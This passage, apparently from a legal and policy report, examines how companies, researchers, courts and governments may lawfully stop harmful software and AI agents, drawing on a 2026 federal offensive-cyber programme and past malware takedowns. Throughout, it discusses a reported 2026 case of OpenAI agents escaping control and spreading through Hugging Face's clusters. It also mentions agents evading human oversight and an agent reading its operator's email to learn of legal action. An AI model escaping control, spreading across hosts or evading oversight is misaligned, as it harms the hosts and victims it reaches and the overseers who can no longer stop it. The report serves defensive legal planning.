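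Once admitted, the company can make commercial agreements with victims and public agencies to receive threat information, as long as it tells the Center about them. A hospital could therefore give its attack logs to a participating company and pay it to look for a response, but could not order an attack. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) predicts that the participants will be mostly defence contractors and small offensive-security firms, with victims supplying information.

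The company next submits a standard form describing the proposed operation and identifying its target. Officials check whether the operation would interfere with the work of other agencies, such as an intelligence service already watching the same server. If the target is an American, the Justice Department must make sure the operation has any authorisation the law requires, including a court order. The directors cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

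The directors must review every proposal and give the company written approval and direction before each operation. A company that had disabled one server would need new approval to attack a different target, unless the first approval covered both.

A company that discovers it has gone beyond its approval must stop, limit its use of what it collected and notify the Center immediately. The memorandum's examples of going beyond approval are hitting an American, a computer in the United States or a computer that an American controls. A company that discovers an imminent attack on American critical infrastructure must also report it, but the memorandum does not let the company stop the attack on its own initiative.

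The memorandum forbids attacks on a group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. This is less strict than CSIS's summary, which says the memorandum forbids attacks on groups associated with foreign states. Officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that works partly for Russian intelligence could still be a target. The looser rule makes approval easier but increases the risk of provoking a government. *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how hard it is to separate criminals from the state in Russia. CSIS thinks resolving such questions could take months of intelligence work, by which time the opportunity to act may have passed.

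### Since August

The directors had until 11 October to set operating procedures. On 15 October the administration was still preparing the programme and looking for people to lead it, and had not decided how to pay or protect companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By early December the administration did not appear to have announced any operation. The directors' first progress report to White House officials is due in February 2027.

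News coverage quickly called the companies "cyber privateers" (Hardy, *Missed the Marque*, 2026), but the memorandum does not offer them a share of what they seize. Cooper and Chertoff explain that the Antideficiency Act also generally stops federal officials from accepting free services, so they expect the government to address payment when it invites companies to bid.

Congress may separately expand the role of contractors. A Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would let contractors carry out some offensive operations themselves, to gain and keep access to adversaries' systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). Only uniformed personnel now do that work for the military, sometimes with tools that contractors supply. A company acting under the provision would serve defence purposes, so it would do little to help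 victims of ordinary crime.

### An escaped agent under the programme

The programme can target only "any foreign group that conducts cyber-enabled crime" against the United States, its people or its interests. That definition fits a ransomware gang that deliberately uses AI agents, but it does not easily fit a runaway agent, because the agent is software and its operator may have committed no crime.

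| The dangerous system | Does the definition cover it? | What a participating company could do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that a foreign gang runs on servers abroad | Yes | Attack it after written approval |
| The same gang's agent on a hijacked American server | Yes, but the server is American | Act only with any further authorisation the law requires |
| An American laboratory's runaway agent | No | Nothing under the programme |
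| A foreign laboratory's runaway agent | Probably not, unless the laboratory is committing a crime | Probably nothing |
| An agent with no known operator | Not without evidence of a foreign criminal group | Look for that evidence by lawful means |

The programme would not have covered OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because OpenAI is an American company. A participating company might still have proposed an operation while Hugging Face could not identify its attacker. If the directors had approved it assuming that foreign criminals were responsible, the company would have had to stop when it learned that the launchpad ran at Modal, another American company. An American laboratory's agent would not become a foreign group by copying itself to a server in another country.

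It is less clear whether a foreign laboratory would qualify. If the laboratory learned that its agent was robbing American banks and let the agent continue, officials could argue that the laboratory was now conducting the crime. That argument would be weak if the agent had escaped without the laboratory's knowledge, since computer crimes generally require intent. Officials might also try to treat the agents as the group, because OpenAI's agents did coordinate their attack, but nothing in the memorandum suggests that "group" means anything other than people or organisations.

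The memorandum's presumption does not solve the problem of an unknown operator. It directs officials to assume that a foreign group has no ties to a government, but it does not cover whether an unidentified attacker is foreign or whether a group is behind the attack at all.

Even where the definition fits, the approval process may be too slow. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in under a day. In that time a company would have to identify the operator, write a proposal, wait for several agencies to check it, and get written approval. The memorandum directs the Center to automate parts of the process where appropriate, which might speed up the paperwork but not the work of identifying who runs an agent. CSIS recommends giving companies a list of permitted targets in advance. That could work for an established gang, but a list made in advance can't include an agent that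 has only just escaped.

The government could write a different definition for AI systems, perhaps based on what the system is doing instead of who runs it. But that would authorise private companies to attack computers belonging to people who had committed no crime, including Americans. The current limits exist to prevent that. For a runaway agent on an American server, calling the host would usually be faster than using the programme and carry less legal risk.

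### What protects the contractor

The memorandum relies on section 1030(f), the exception for authorised law-enforcement and intelligence work, and treats a company's operation as a federal one, carried out on the government's behalf and under its supervision. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) overstates the result by describing it as federal immunity from prosecution. The memorandum does not mention immunity, and its last clause provides that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has squarely decided whether section 1030(f) protects a private company working for the government.

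The federal government generally cannot be sued without its consent. A contractor facing a civil claim can sometimes share that protection, which lawyers call derivative immunity. In the leading case, *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company building dikes in the Missouri River for the government had washed away part of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable for carrying out the government's instructions, provided that the government had validly authorized the work and the company had not exceeded that authority.

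Both conditions could be hard to meet in a cyber operation. Suppose officials approve the shutdown of a criminal gang's server in Romania, and the company's tool also disables a dental clinic's server next to it. The company has a good argument for immunity if the gang sues, but a much weaker one if the clinic does, because the officials didn't authorise an attack on the clinic. If a court decided that section 1030(f) does not cover private companies, the clinic could also argue that the government had no valid authority to give.

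A contractor that disobeys the government's instructions is less likely to get immunity. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), a marketing company had allegedly sent Navy recruiting messages to people who had not agreed to receive them, against the Navy's instructions. The Supreme Court refused to give the company immunity on those facts. The Court's recent decision in *Hencely v. Fluor* concerned a soldier's suit against a military contractor over a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. Cooper and Chertoff read it as denying contractors immunity for conduct that the government did not specifically order or authorise.

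This makes the wording of the approval important. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*, a law-firm article, advises companies to get explicit instructions for every aspect of an operation. That is practical when a person carries out each step, but much harder when the company uses an AI agent that chooses its own steps. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that evades human oversight or its operating limits would by definition be acting outside government supervision. The company could then lose its protection and, as Crowell & Moring notes, perhaps its bond.

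State prosecution is another risk. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court stopped California from trying a deputy federal marshal who had shot a man while protecting a Supreme Court justice. It is uncertain whether the same immunity would protect a company's employee, who is not a federal officer, for breaking a state computer-crime law during an approved operation. Courts in other countries need not follow American immunity rules, and a contractor that disabled a server in London could face charges under the Computer Misuse Act.

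An approved operation could also force a company to reveal its methods. Crowell & Moring warns that if the operation leads to a criminal trial in the United States, defence lawyers may ask for the company's code and question its staff. A security firm might lose a valuable tool by disclosing how it works, even if nobody sued the firm.

CSIS wants Congress to give participating companies blanket legal protection for a year and then review it. That would encourage companies to join, but it would leave the dental clinic with nobody to sue unless the government agreed to pay. An indemnity would serve both the clinic and the company better. Federal procurement rules already allow indemnities for some unusually hazardous work, but the August memorandum does not promise one.

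Relying on a presidential instruction alone has long been dangerous. In 1799 Captain George Little of the US Navy seized a Danish ship sailing from a French port. The president's instructions covered ships sailing to or from French ports, but the statute covered only ships sailing to them. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that the instructions could not make the seizure lawful and that Little had to pay the damages himself. Congress reimbursed him in 1807.

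## Researchers and volunteers acting on strangers' machines

The 2019 hack-back bill would have protected victims and the firms they hired, and the August 2026 programme covers government contractors. Neither applies to an outsider who finds a way to stop a dangerous program. Security researchers have been in that position with malicious software for more than twenty years, and their record is the best available evidence of how outsiders might treat AI agents.

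The comparison with malicious software has one serious flaw, which is that an AI agent's operator usually pays for the server it runs on and may want the agent restored. Malicious software runs on its victims' computers against their wishes, so hardly anyone with a lawful interest objects when it stops.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began spreading between Windows computers, encrypting their files and demanding payment. Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service cancelled or postponed operations and X-rays. The security firm Kaspersky initially counted more than 45,000 attacks in 74 countries, IBTimes UK reported.

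Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who writes as MalwareTech, got a copy that afternoon and saw it contact an unregistered web domain, which he registered for about $10. His *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) explains that this was routine, and that he had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year. Whoever holds the domain can direct the infected computers' traffic to a server called a sinkhole, count the victims and sometimes cut off the criminals' control.

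WannaCry checked the domain before encrypting anything and shut down if it got an answer, so Hutchins had stopped the outbreak by registering the domain, without knowing it. At about 6:30 that evening, an employee who had examined the code wrongly told him that the registration had triggered the encryption. Hutchins then ran the program once with the domain reachable and once with it blocked, and it encrypted his files only when the domain was blocked.

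Hutchins was lucky, because he had acted before he knew what the domain did. But he had not entered anyone's computer, and he needed no more permission than anyone else buying a domain. Afterwards, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made sure nobody mistook his sinkhole for the criminals' equipment, and the FBI helped notify victims abroad. American authorities arrested him that August, but over banking malware he had written years earlier.

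After registering the domain, he also had to keep the sinkhole online, because WannaCry encrypted files whenever the domain failed to answer. On the first afternoon, the sinkhole came close to its maximum load. It also did not work against altered versions of WannaCry. Three days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported that the firm had registered a second domain, used by a new sample, and that this domain was receiving about one connection a second.

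Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that someone was bound to register the first domain because the practice is so common. If so, legal risk does little to deter such registrations.

### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each day, its early versions generated a list of 250 domains and checked them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those domains to send new code to the infected machines. Researchers worked out how Conficker generated the list and began registering the domains first.

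In an earlier attempt at this, the security firm FireEye held the domains of Srizbi, another network of hijacked computers, for about two weeks in late 2008. The criminals regained control after FireEye could no longer afford to continue.

Conficker's opponents avoided most of the cost of registering domains by recruiting the organisations that run the domain system. Microsoft, security firms, academics and the registries for endings such as .com and .biz formed the Conficker Working Group in early 2009. ICANN, which coordinates internet names worldwide, waived its registration fees. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, the group had no official sponsor. Each registry relied on its control over the names it managed.

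Conficker's author responded with a version that used a daily list of 50,000 domains with more than 100 endings, mostly country codes. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries in those countries to block the domains. Most agreed, though a few said doing so would break domestic rules, and some wanted a court order before blocking a domain that somebody already owned. When the new version began checking its list on 1 April 2009, the group had blocked every domain on it.

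Even before that, in March, the group failed to register two or three domains (the study gives both figures), and more machines upgraded to the new version. The members were mostly volunteers with full-time jobs, and one of them recalled, "We couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do." Some country registries later stopped blocking domains.

Some domains on the list belonged to innocent parties. Infected computers were due to contact a Southwest Airlines domain on 13 March, so the company redirected it in advance to keep them from swamping its website. The study found that the group rarely shut down legitimate sites by mistake and promptly restored those it did. That finding rests on interviews with 15 members of the group, who also reviewed the draft, and the sites' owners might have given a different account.

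Removing the worm went much worse. A year after its release, between 5 and 13 million computers were still infected with the early versions, and members of the group used phrases like "absolute failure" to describe the clean-up. According to the study, this was due to a lack of authority or resources. Rodney Joffe, who led the group for part of its life, argued in 2009 that laws against running a program on someone's computer without permission had stopped scientists from releasing the equivalent of vaccines.

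The law was probably only part of the reason. Conficker's author had used encryption, so controlling a domain did not let the group send commands to the infected machines. The worm had also reached computers attached to hospital equipment, where an unexpected clean-up might have done more harm than a dormant infection.

### Retadup and PlugX

Two later operations did delete malware from strangers' computers, both with official approval.

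The Retadup worm used its victims' machines to generate cryptocurrency. The antivirus company Avast found a design flaw that would let whoever controlled the worm's server make the connected copies delete themselves. Most of the servers were in France, so Avast took its removal plan to the cybercrime unit of the Gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces. According to SecurityWeek, the gendarmes obtained a copy of the main server from its hosting company and gave Avast a version without the victims' private data.

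A French prosecutor then approved the clean-up, and in July 2019 the authorities replaced the criminals' server with one that triggered the deletion. The FBI dealt with the part of the network in the United States. Avast put the total at 850,000 infections.

Most of those computers were in Latin America. A French prosecutor's approval made the operation lawful in France, but it could not replace the consent of a computer's owner in Lima. Any objections from owners attracted little attention, perhaps because few owners knew that the worm had been on their computers.

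The French security firm Sekoia had even more direct control over PlugX, a spying program linked to China's Ministry of State Security. One version copies itself onto USB drives. In September 2023 Sekoia paid $7 for an internet address that copies of this version contacted for orders. More than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted it during the next six months, and 90,000 to 100,000 did so each day.

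Sekoia then discovered that it could order the program to delete itself. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), a conference presentation by two Sekoia researchers, showed that the same single reply worked on every machine. This method would leave infected USB drives as they were. A more thorough method would clean any drive plugged in at the time, but it meant running Sekoia's own program on the victim's computer, deleting files and rearranging folders. The researchers called that "very intrusive".

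The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* reports that the firm's researchers worried about legal challenges and left the decision to use either method to each country's authorities. Within a week Sekoia built a website where officials could see the infections in their own country and choose which networks to clean. The deletion command went only to those networks.

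Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data, 22 expressed interest in a clean-up and ten carried one out, under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor and the Gendarmerie. They mostly used the simpler method, sending 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses. In the United States, the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks under warrants, according to CyberScoop.

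The ten countries' total is only about 6 per cent of the number of addresses Sekoia saw in a day. Sekoia explained in a December 2024 report, quoted by The Hacker News (2024), that the countries asking for help were not the most infected and that some had selected only certain networks. The work had also started slowly. The French operation began on 18 July 2024, ten months after Sekoia took over the address.

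PlugX is the clearest case in this section of an outsider who could have acted but held back for legal reasons. It is weaker evidence that the delay did much harm. Sekoia already held the address used to send the worm orders, so nobody else could use it, although the worm could still copy itself onto USB drives. Sekoia's caution was also reasonable, because the machines belonged to strangers in more than 170 countries.

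### Welchia and BrickerBot

Other people have altered strangers' machines without anyone's permission. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later an unknown author released Welchia, apparently as a cure. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author programmed it to remove itself at the start of 2004.

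But Welchia looked for more computers to repair by sending out test messages, and it sent so many that it clogged the networks it was on. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada, slowed the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet and infected cash machines at two banks. In September it put the State Department's system for screening visa applicants out of action for several hours. The author could not have tested it on all those networks and had no way to call it back.

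BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, looked for cameras, routers and other devices that still had their factory passwords and deliberately corrupted their storage, often so badly that owners had to replace the devices. The security firm Radware recorded 1,895 attempts against a single decoy device in four days. BrickerBot's creator, who used the name Janit0r, claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices by that December, but nobody has confirmed the figure.

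Janit0r had reason to worry about the danger. The previous year criminals had used hundreds of thousands of such devices to knock major websites offline, and neither the makers nor the owners were fixing them. But the remedy harmed the owners. In April 2017 customers of Sierra Tel, a small telephone company in California, lost internet service and also telephone service, which a household may need to call an ambulance. Janit0r said BrickerBot had been active on the network at the time. In July about 60,000 modems belonging to customers of an Indian telephone company stopped working, and Janit0r claimed responsibility.

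Welchia and BrickerBot turned out much worse than the Retadup and PlugX cleanups, and the lack of approval from a court or agency was only part of the reason. Avast and Sekoia each used a command that removed only the malware, and Sekoia could choose which networks received it, while Welchia and BrickerBot broke into every machine they could reach. Official review still helped the cleanups, because it gave someone else the chance to ask which machines a command would affect.

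### Protection for finding flaws

In the United States, researchers rely mainly on a Department of Justice policy, announced in May 2022, that directs federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely for the "testing, investigation, and/or correction" of a security flaw. The researcher must design the work to avoid any harm to people and use the results mainly to improve security. Before bringing any charge under the Act, a prosecutor must consult the department's computer-crime specialists, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if the specialists recommend against the charge.

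An intervener might be able to rely on the word "correction". A researcher who finds an unlocked application that an agent is using as its base, and locks it, has arguably corrected a flaw. Shutting down the agent is harder to describe as correction, since the agent may be running exactly as its operator built it. If the shutdown could foreseeably interrupt a service that people depend on, the researcher would also struggle to show that it was designed to avoid harm.

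A law firm warns in an article on Mondaq that the policy gives researchers no concrete assurance against liability, because it does not affect civil claims under the Act. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors, and the department could withdraw it without congressional approval.

AI companies can give a different kind of permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies' terms of service forbid many useful tests, such as attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

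The paper proposed that developers offer two safe harbours. The legal one would protect good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules, and the technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or non-profit groups could vouch for researchers, so that criminals could not get protection just by claiming to be testing. Alternatively, companies could offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

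None of the seven developers the paper compared in March 2024 offered a full legal safe harbour. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere offered partial ones, and OpenAI had extended its own to academic research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

Some of the largest developers have since turned to evaluators of their own choosing. Perez notes that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal for embedded evaluators. That arrangement does not protect a stranger who comes across a rogue agent. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. If a small firm builds its agent on OpenAI's model, OpenAI's promise to researchers does not stop the small firm from suing them.

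Belgium and Portugal have passed laws that protect researchers. Since February 2023, Belgium has let people look for flaws in an organisation's systems without its permission. Under the current version, from 2024, the researcher must send a first report to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of the discovery and a full one within 72. The researcher may do only what is necessary to show that the flaw exists, which will rarely include switching off the system.

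Portugal's exemption for researchers, added in December 2025, requires them to report any flaw they find immediately and not to profit from it beyond their ordinary pay. Researchers lose the protection if they interrupt a service or alter or delete data, so it covers almost no way of stopping an AI agent.

### Finding a harmful agent today

Suppose an American researcher notices an AI agent breaking into small online shops and cannot tell who operates it. The researcher's safest option is to watch what the agent does in public and keep dated copies.

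Reporting the attack is nearly as safe. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act counts an individual as a private entity, so while the Act is in force, a researcher who follows its procedures is protected from lawsuits for sending technical details of the attack to the host or the shops. The researcher should describe what happened without guessing who is responsible, because a false accusation can lead to a lawsuit.

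The researcher might also find that the agent depends on something nobody owns, such as a lapsed domain, and buy it. Hutchins and Sekoia both started this way, and neither had to enter anyone's computer. Hutchins didn't know he was stopping anything, but an operator could argue that someone who buys a domain to stop an agent, and then answers its requests, has knowingly sent information to cause damage. The argument looks weak if the server only accepts connections, as any website does, but no court seems to have considered it. The researcher might also start receiving stolen customer records, and would need to decide quickly whom to give them to.

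Sending the agent an order to stop is riskier, and Sekoia would not do the equivalent without official approval, even though its legal position was better than most researchers' would be. Sekoia held the address that the infected machines were contacting for instructions, and the machines' owners had no reason to want PlugX. An agent's operator, by contrast, may have a business that depends on the agent. Impersonating the owner, as the stranger did with the agent in Perez's example, would be riskier still, because deception undermines any argument that the researcher had permission.

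A researcher could instead leave the agent alone and patch the vulnerability it is exploiting on a third party's server. The 2022 policy might prevent a federal prosecution for that, but the server's owner could still sue if the patch broke something. Logging in to the agent's own server to disable it falls outside all of these protections, and the researcher would have little more than an untested necessity defence. A countermeasure that spreads by itself would be the hardest to defend, because its author cannot know whose machines it will enter.

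It is usually better for a researcher who knows how to stop the agent to give the method to someone entitled to use it, as Avast and Sekoia did. But that may be too slow for an AI agent. Retadup and PlugX received their commands from a server, so officials did not have to hurry once the right people controlled it. An agent that plans its own next step may keep going after losing contact with everyone. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters within hours on a Saturday, when a researcher with the right method would have had to reach someone at the host or the operator.

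## Court-authorised takedowns and government stop orders

A court order gives an intervener permission in advance, which a defence of necessity can't do. Since 2010 companies have used such orders for takedowns, seizing or disabling servers, domains or accounts used to cause harm. Governments can get wider orders from a court, and officials can sometimes order a halt themselves. Lawyers developed most of these procedures for use against criminals, and the procedures work less well against a runaway AI agent.

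### Waledac

Waledac was a network of tens of thousands of hijacked computers that sent spam and spread malicious software. *Microsoft Wins Botnet Battle in Court* (Prince, 2010) reports that Microsoft investigated it for months with partners including the security firm Symantec and the University of Washington. On 22 February 2010, a federal judge in Virginia heard Microsoft's suit against 27 unnamed defendants in private and granted a temporary restraining order the same day, according to ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*. Such an order lasts only until the court can hear both sides. The order made VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, switch off the domains that Waledac's controllers used to send commands. Microsoft's Tim Cranton put the number of domains at 277.

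The domain owners did not know about the case until their domains stopped working. Defendants normally have a right to notice, but *DNS Abuse*, a presentation in ICANN's archive, explains that notice would have let Waledac's controllers move the network and destroy evidence. Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to issue a temporary order without notice if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could respond. The applicant's lawyer must also explain in writing why the court should not require notice. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to an extension.

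Once the court lifted the seal, the owners had until 8 March to contest the order. The Domains' *Microsoft Gets Hundreds Of Domains Shut Down By A Federal Court* (2010) reported that one owner said he had done nothing wrong, and that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had warned about vigilantism. An innocent owner could get the domain back, but would lose it before having a chance to contest the order.

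Waledac's controllers never came to court. They knew about the case, because they tried to flood Microsoft's law firm with traffic and threatened one of the researchers, according to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010). On 27 October, eight months after its first order, the court entered a default judgment and permanently transferred 276 domains to Microsoft.

The takedown cut off the criminals' commands but did not clean the infected computers. Microsoft still counted more than 58,000 infected internet addresses at the end of August, though this mattered little while nobody could send those computers commands.

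### What the judge has to find

Google's 2025 case against the BadBox 2.0 botnet shows the test in more detail. The botnet consisted of more than ten million devices running open-source Android software. Its controllers used the devices for advertising fraud and sold other criminals access to them. A judge in New York granted a temporary restraining order on 30 May, extended it on 6 June, and replaced it on 27 June with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues.

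Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025), Google had to establish four things:

- **Irreparable harm.** The controllers could use the botnet for a large attack at any moment, and were unlikely to pay damages if Google won.
- **Likely success.** Google showed that it would probably win its claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the federal racketeering statute.
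- **Balance of hardships.** The controllers had no legitimate reason to go on infecting devices.
- **Public interest.** The botnet was infecting new devices and defrauding more people every day.

Google also deposited a $75,000 bond. Rule 65(c) generally requires a bond to compensate any party the court restrains by mistake. In most federal courts the bond also caps that compensation, unless the applicant acted in bad faith. A company that lost $400,000 because of a mistaken order might therefore recover only $75,000. The cap makes a court order a stronger liability shield, because the applicant knows before acting roughly what an honest mistake would cost. The rule only covers parties to the case, though, so a bystander who lost service would probably have no claim on the bond.

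The order requires registries to help transfer the domains to Google, mostly within three to five business days. It does this under the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts give orders to people outside a case when the case would otherwise be ineffective. The court only asks hosts to use their "best efforts" to block traffic, disable servers and preserve the evidence, but hosts must not warn the defendants first. If a host finds innocent material on a listed domain, the court asks it to move the material elsewhere and tell the owner.

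No clause in the order protects a host that complies. A registry sued by a customer can argue that it had to obey the court, and courts have often given immunity to people who carry out a valid order as written. A host that acted on a request has a weaker version of that argument and would probably also rely on the suspension clause in its contract with the customer.

### Fox Tempest

Microsoft's 2026 case against Fox Tempest, a criminal service that helped disguise malware as legitimate software, required a lot of work before the court order. Windows treats a program as more trustworthy if it carries a valid code-signing certificate. Fox Tempest used false identities to get certificates from Microsoft and charged criminals thousands of dollars to sign their malware.

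Microsoft first acted on its own systems, revoking more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the defendants carried on. The court later cited that failure as a reason to intervene, according to Internet Cases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026). Investigators also approached a seller of the service undercover and traced the servers behind it (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool*, 2026).

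Microsoft filed its suit on 5 May and got a restraining order three days later. It redirected the group's domains to its own server and took down about 1,000 accounts. Cloudzy, a Dubai hosting company, helped disable hundreds of virtual machines. Its cooperation was valuable because an American judge can't easily compel a company in Dubai. The court held its next hearing on 22 May and granted a preliminary injunction.

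A second Microsoft case, against the people behind the Amadey and StealC malware, moved faster at first. The dates below come partly from the docket on Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) page and, for Fox Tempest, from Hoodline's *Microsoft Torches Fox Tempest Ring That Put Ransomware in Disguise* (2026).

| Stage | Waledac, 2010 | Fox Tempest, 2026 | Amadey-StealC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing to restraining order | Same day | 3 days | 1 day |
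| Restraining order to public notice | Within days | 11 days | 13 days |
| Restraining order to preliminary injunction | Not reported | 14 days | 26 days |
| Restraining order to final judgment | About 8 months | Not reported | Not reported |

Fox Tempest tried to move its customers to another signing service after the takedown, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). Google's order lets it respond to such moves by returning to court to add new domains, but each return takes time, and a host abroad may require a separate case. When Microsoft pursued RedVDS, a service that rented servers to criminals, it went to a British court as well as one in Florida because the host was British. The British case was Microsoft's first major legal action outside the United States, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*.

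### The No-IP seizure

A takedown is riskier when the target shares its infrastructure with innocent people. Dynamic DNS services, for example, give a home computer or security camera a permanent name even though its internet address keeps changing. Criminals use them too, because they can point the same name at a new server whenever a provider shuts down the old one. In 2012 a court gave Microsoft temporary control of the name servers for one such service, 3322.org. Microsoft had found 500 strains of malware on more than 70,000 of the service's subdomains, according to Krebs on Security.

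Microsoft tried something similar in June 2014 against No-IP, a dynamic DNS service run by a Nevada company called Vitalwerks. It applied under seal for a court order on 19 June, and a federal judge in Nevada granted it a week later. On 30 June Microsoft took over more than 20 of the company's domains. It meant to block roughly 18,000 harmful hostnames and let all other traffic through.

Much of the other traffic did not get through. No-IP said about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had restored service by the next morning, which No-IP disputed. Microsoft returned the domains within days. On 9 July the two companies announced a settlement in which Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the criminals.

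No-IP said that it had a team for dealing with abuse and that Microsoft had never contacted it about these names. The judge had heard only from Microsoft and so could not weigh that answer. Secrecy makes sense against a criminal who would flee, but Vitalwerks, which ran No-IP, was an established company that Microsoft could easily have contacted. An intervener seeking an order against a legitimate cloud host should expect a judge who knows about the No-IP case to ask why the host was not contacted first.

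### Coreflood and the FBI's warrants

Private takedowns mostly cut infected computers off from their controllers. The US government has gone further and sent commands to the computers themselves.

Coreflood was a botnet that stole banking details and had infected more than two million computers. On 12 April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut granted the government a restraining order against 13 unidentified defendants. Agents seized the command servers, and the Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit, ran a replacement server. When an infected computer in the United States contacted this server for instructions, the server sent a command that stopped Coreflood. The program started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command. Contacts from American machines fell from nearly 800,000 on 13 April to fewer than 100,000 on 22 April.

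The government asked identified owners of infected computers for written consent before deleting Coreflood, rather than relying on that order, because removing the program changes a computer more permanently than stopping it and could go wrong. The Coreflood operation is the closest precedent for pausing an AI agent by command. A private organisation did the technical work under a court order, with the government as the plaintiff.

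Ten years later the FBI deleted malicious software without asking the owners first. Hackers had broken into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small scripts that let them return. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had them in April 2021. On 9 April a federal court in Texas issued a warrant that let the FBI copy each web shell as evidence and then delete it remotely. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malware, and it tried to notify the owners afterwards.

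The FBI used nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 to send PlugX the self-deletion command that Sekoia had identified. The FBI first tested the command to check that it would not affect the computers' legitimate functions.

These operations relied on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Since 2016, the rule has let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. A private researcher cannot apply for such a warrant and would need the FBI to seek one.

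The rule would suit an AI agent that had spread to hijacked machines across the country. It is less suited to an agent running on a server its operator rents, because nobody has hacked that server. If the FBI knew where the server was, it could ask a local judge for an ordinary warrant, and the operator would not have to be guilty of anything. But a warrant requires probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime or property connected with one. If an agent broke into a hospital without any person intending it to, the government might struggle to identify a crime.

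### Suing over an AI agent

A private suit faces the same difficulty, because an AI agent is not a legal person and a court cannot restrain it directly. The plaintiff must sue whoever operates the agent, but can do so without knowing who that is. On 13 July 2026 Hugging Face could have sued the unknown operators of the agents attacking it, as Microsoft sued Waledac's controllers.

Hugging Face would have found it harder to show that it would probably win. The judge in the BadBox case found that the defendants had intentionally sent malware to people's devices, but OpenAI had not intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. A plaintiff that knew the operator had lost control of its agent might do better with negligence or nuisance claims, which can apply without an intent to attack. Those are state-law claims, however, and a plaintiff that could not identify the defendant might have to bring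 them in state court. A plaintiff that did not yet know the operator had lost control might sincerely allege a deliberate attack and have to correct the allegation later.

The balance of hardships could also be closer than in a botnet case. The agent attacking a hospital may also be answering a shop's customers, while no court will worry about a botnet's lost business. A judge would have good reason to order that the agent be paused and its files preserved, as the BadBox order did with the botnet's servers, and to leave deletion until after a full hearing.

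The usual argument for seeking an order without notice is that the defendant would hide the evidence. That argument is weak against a company that has lost control of its agent, because the company has no obvious reason to do so. The plaintiff might instead argue that the agent could read the operator's email and learn of the application, which is more plausible now than it once was. In most cases, telephoning the operator would be better than either secrecy or email, and it might make the lawsuit unnecessary.

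Courts may soon have to consider whether to stop known AI companies from developing frontier AI. In November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze that development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). Because the suit concerns a whole line of research, it will not establish how quickly a hospital can get an order against one AI agent.

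### Whether a court is fast enough

Federal courts can hear urgent applications outside office hours, and Microsoft obtained the Amadey-StealC order in a day, but it prepares its cases before it files them. If Hugging Face had filed on Monday 13 July, the day it locked the agents out, and received an order as quickly, the order would have come on Tuesday, after the agents had spread through its clusters over the weekend.

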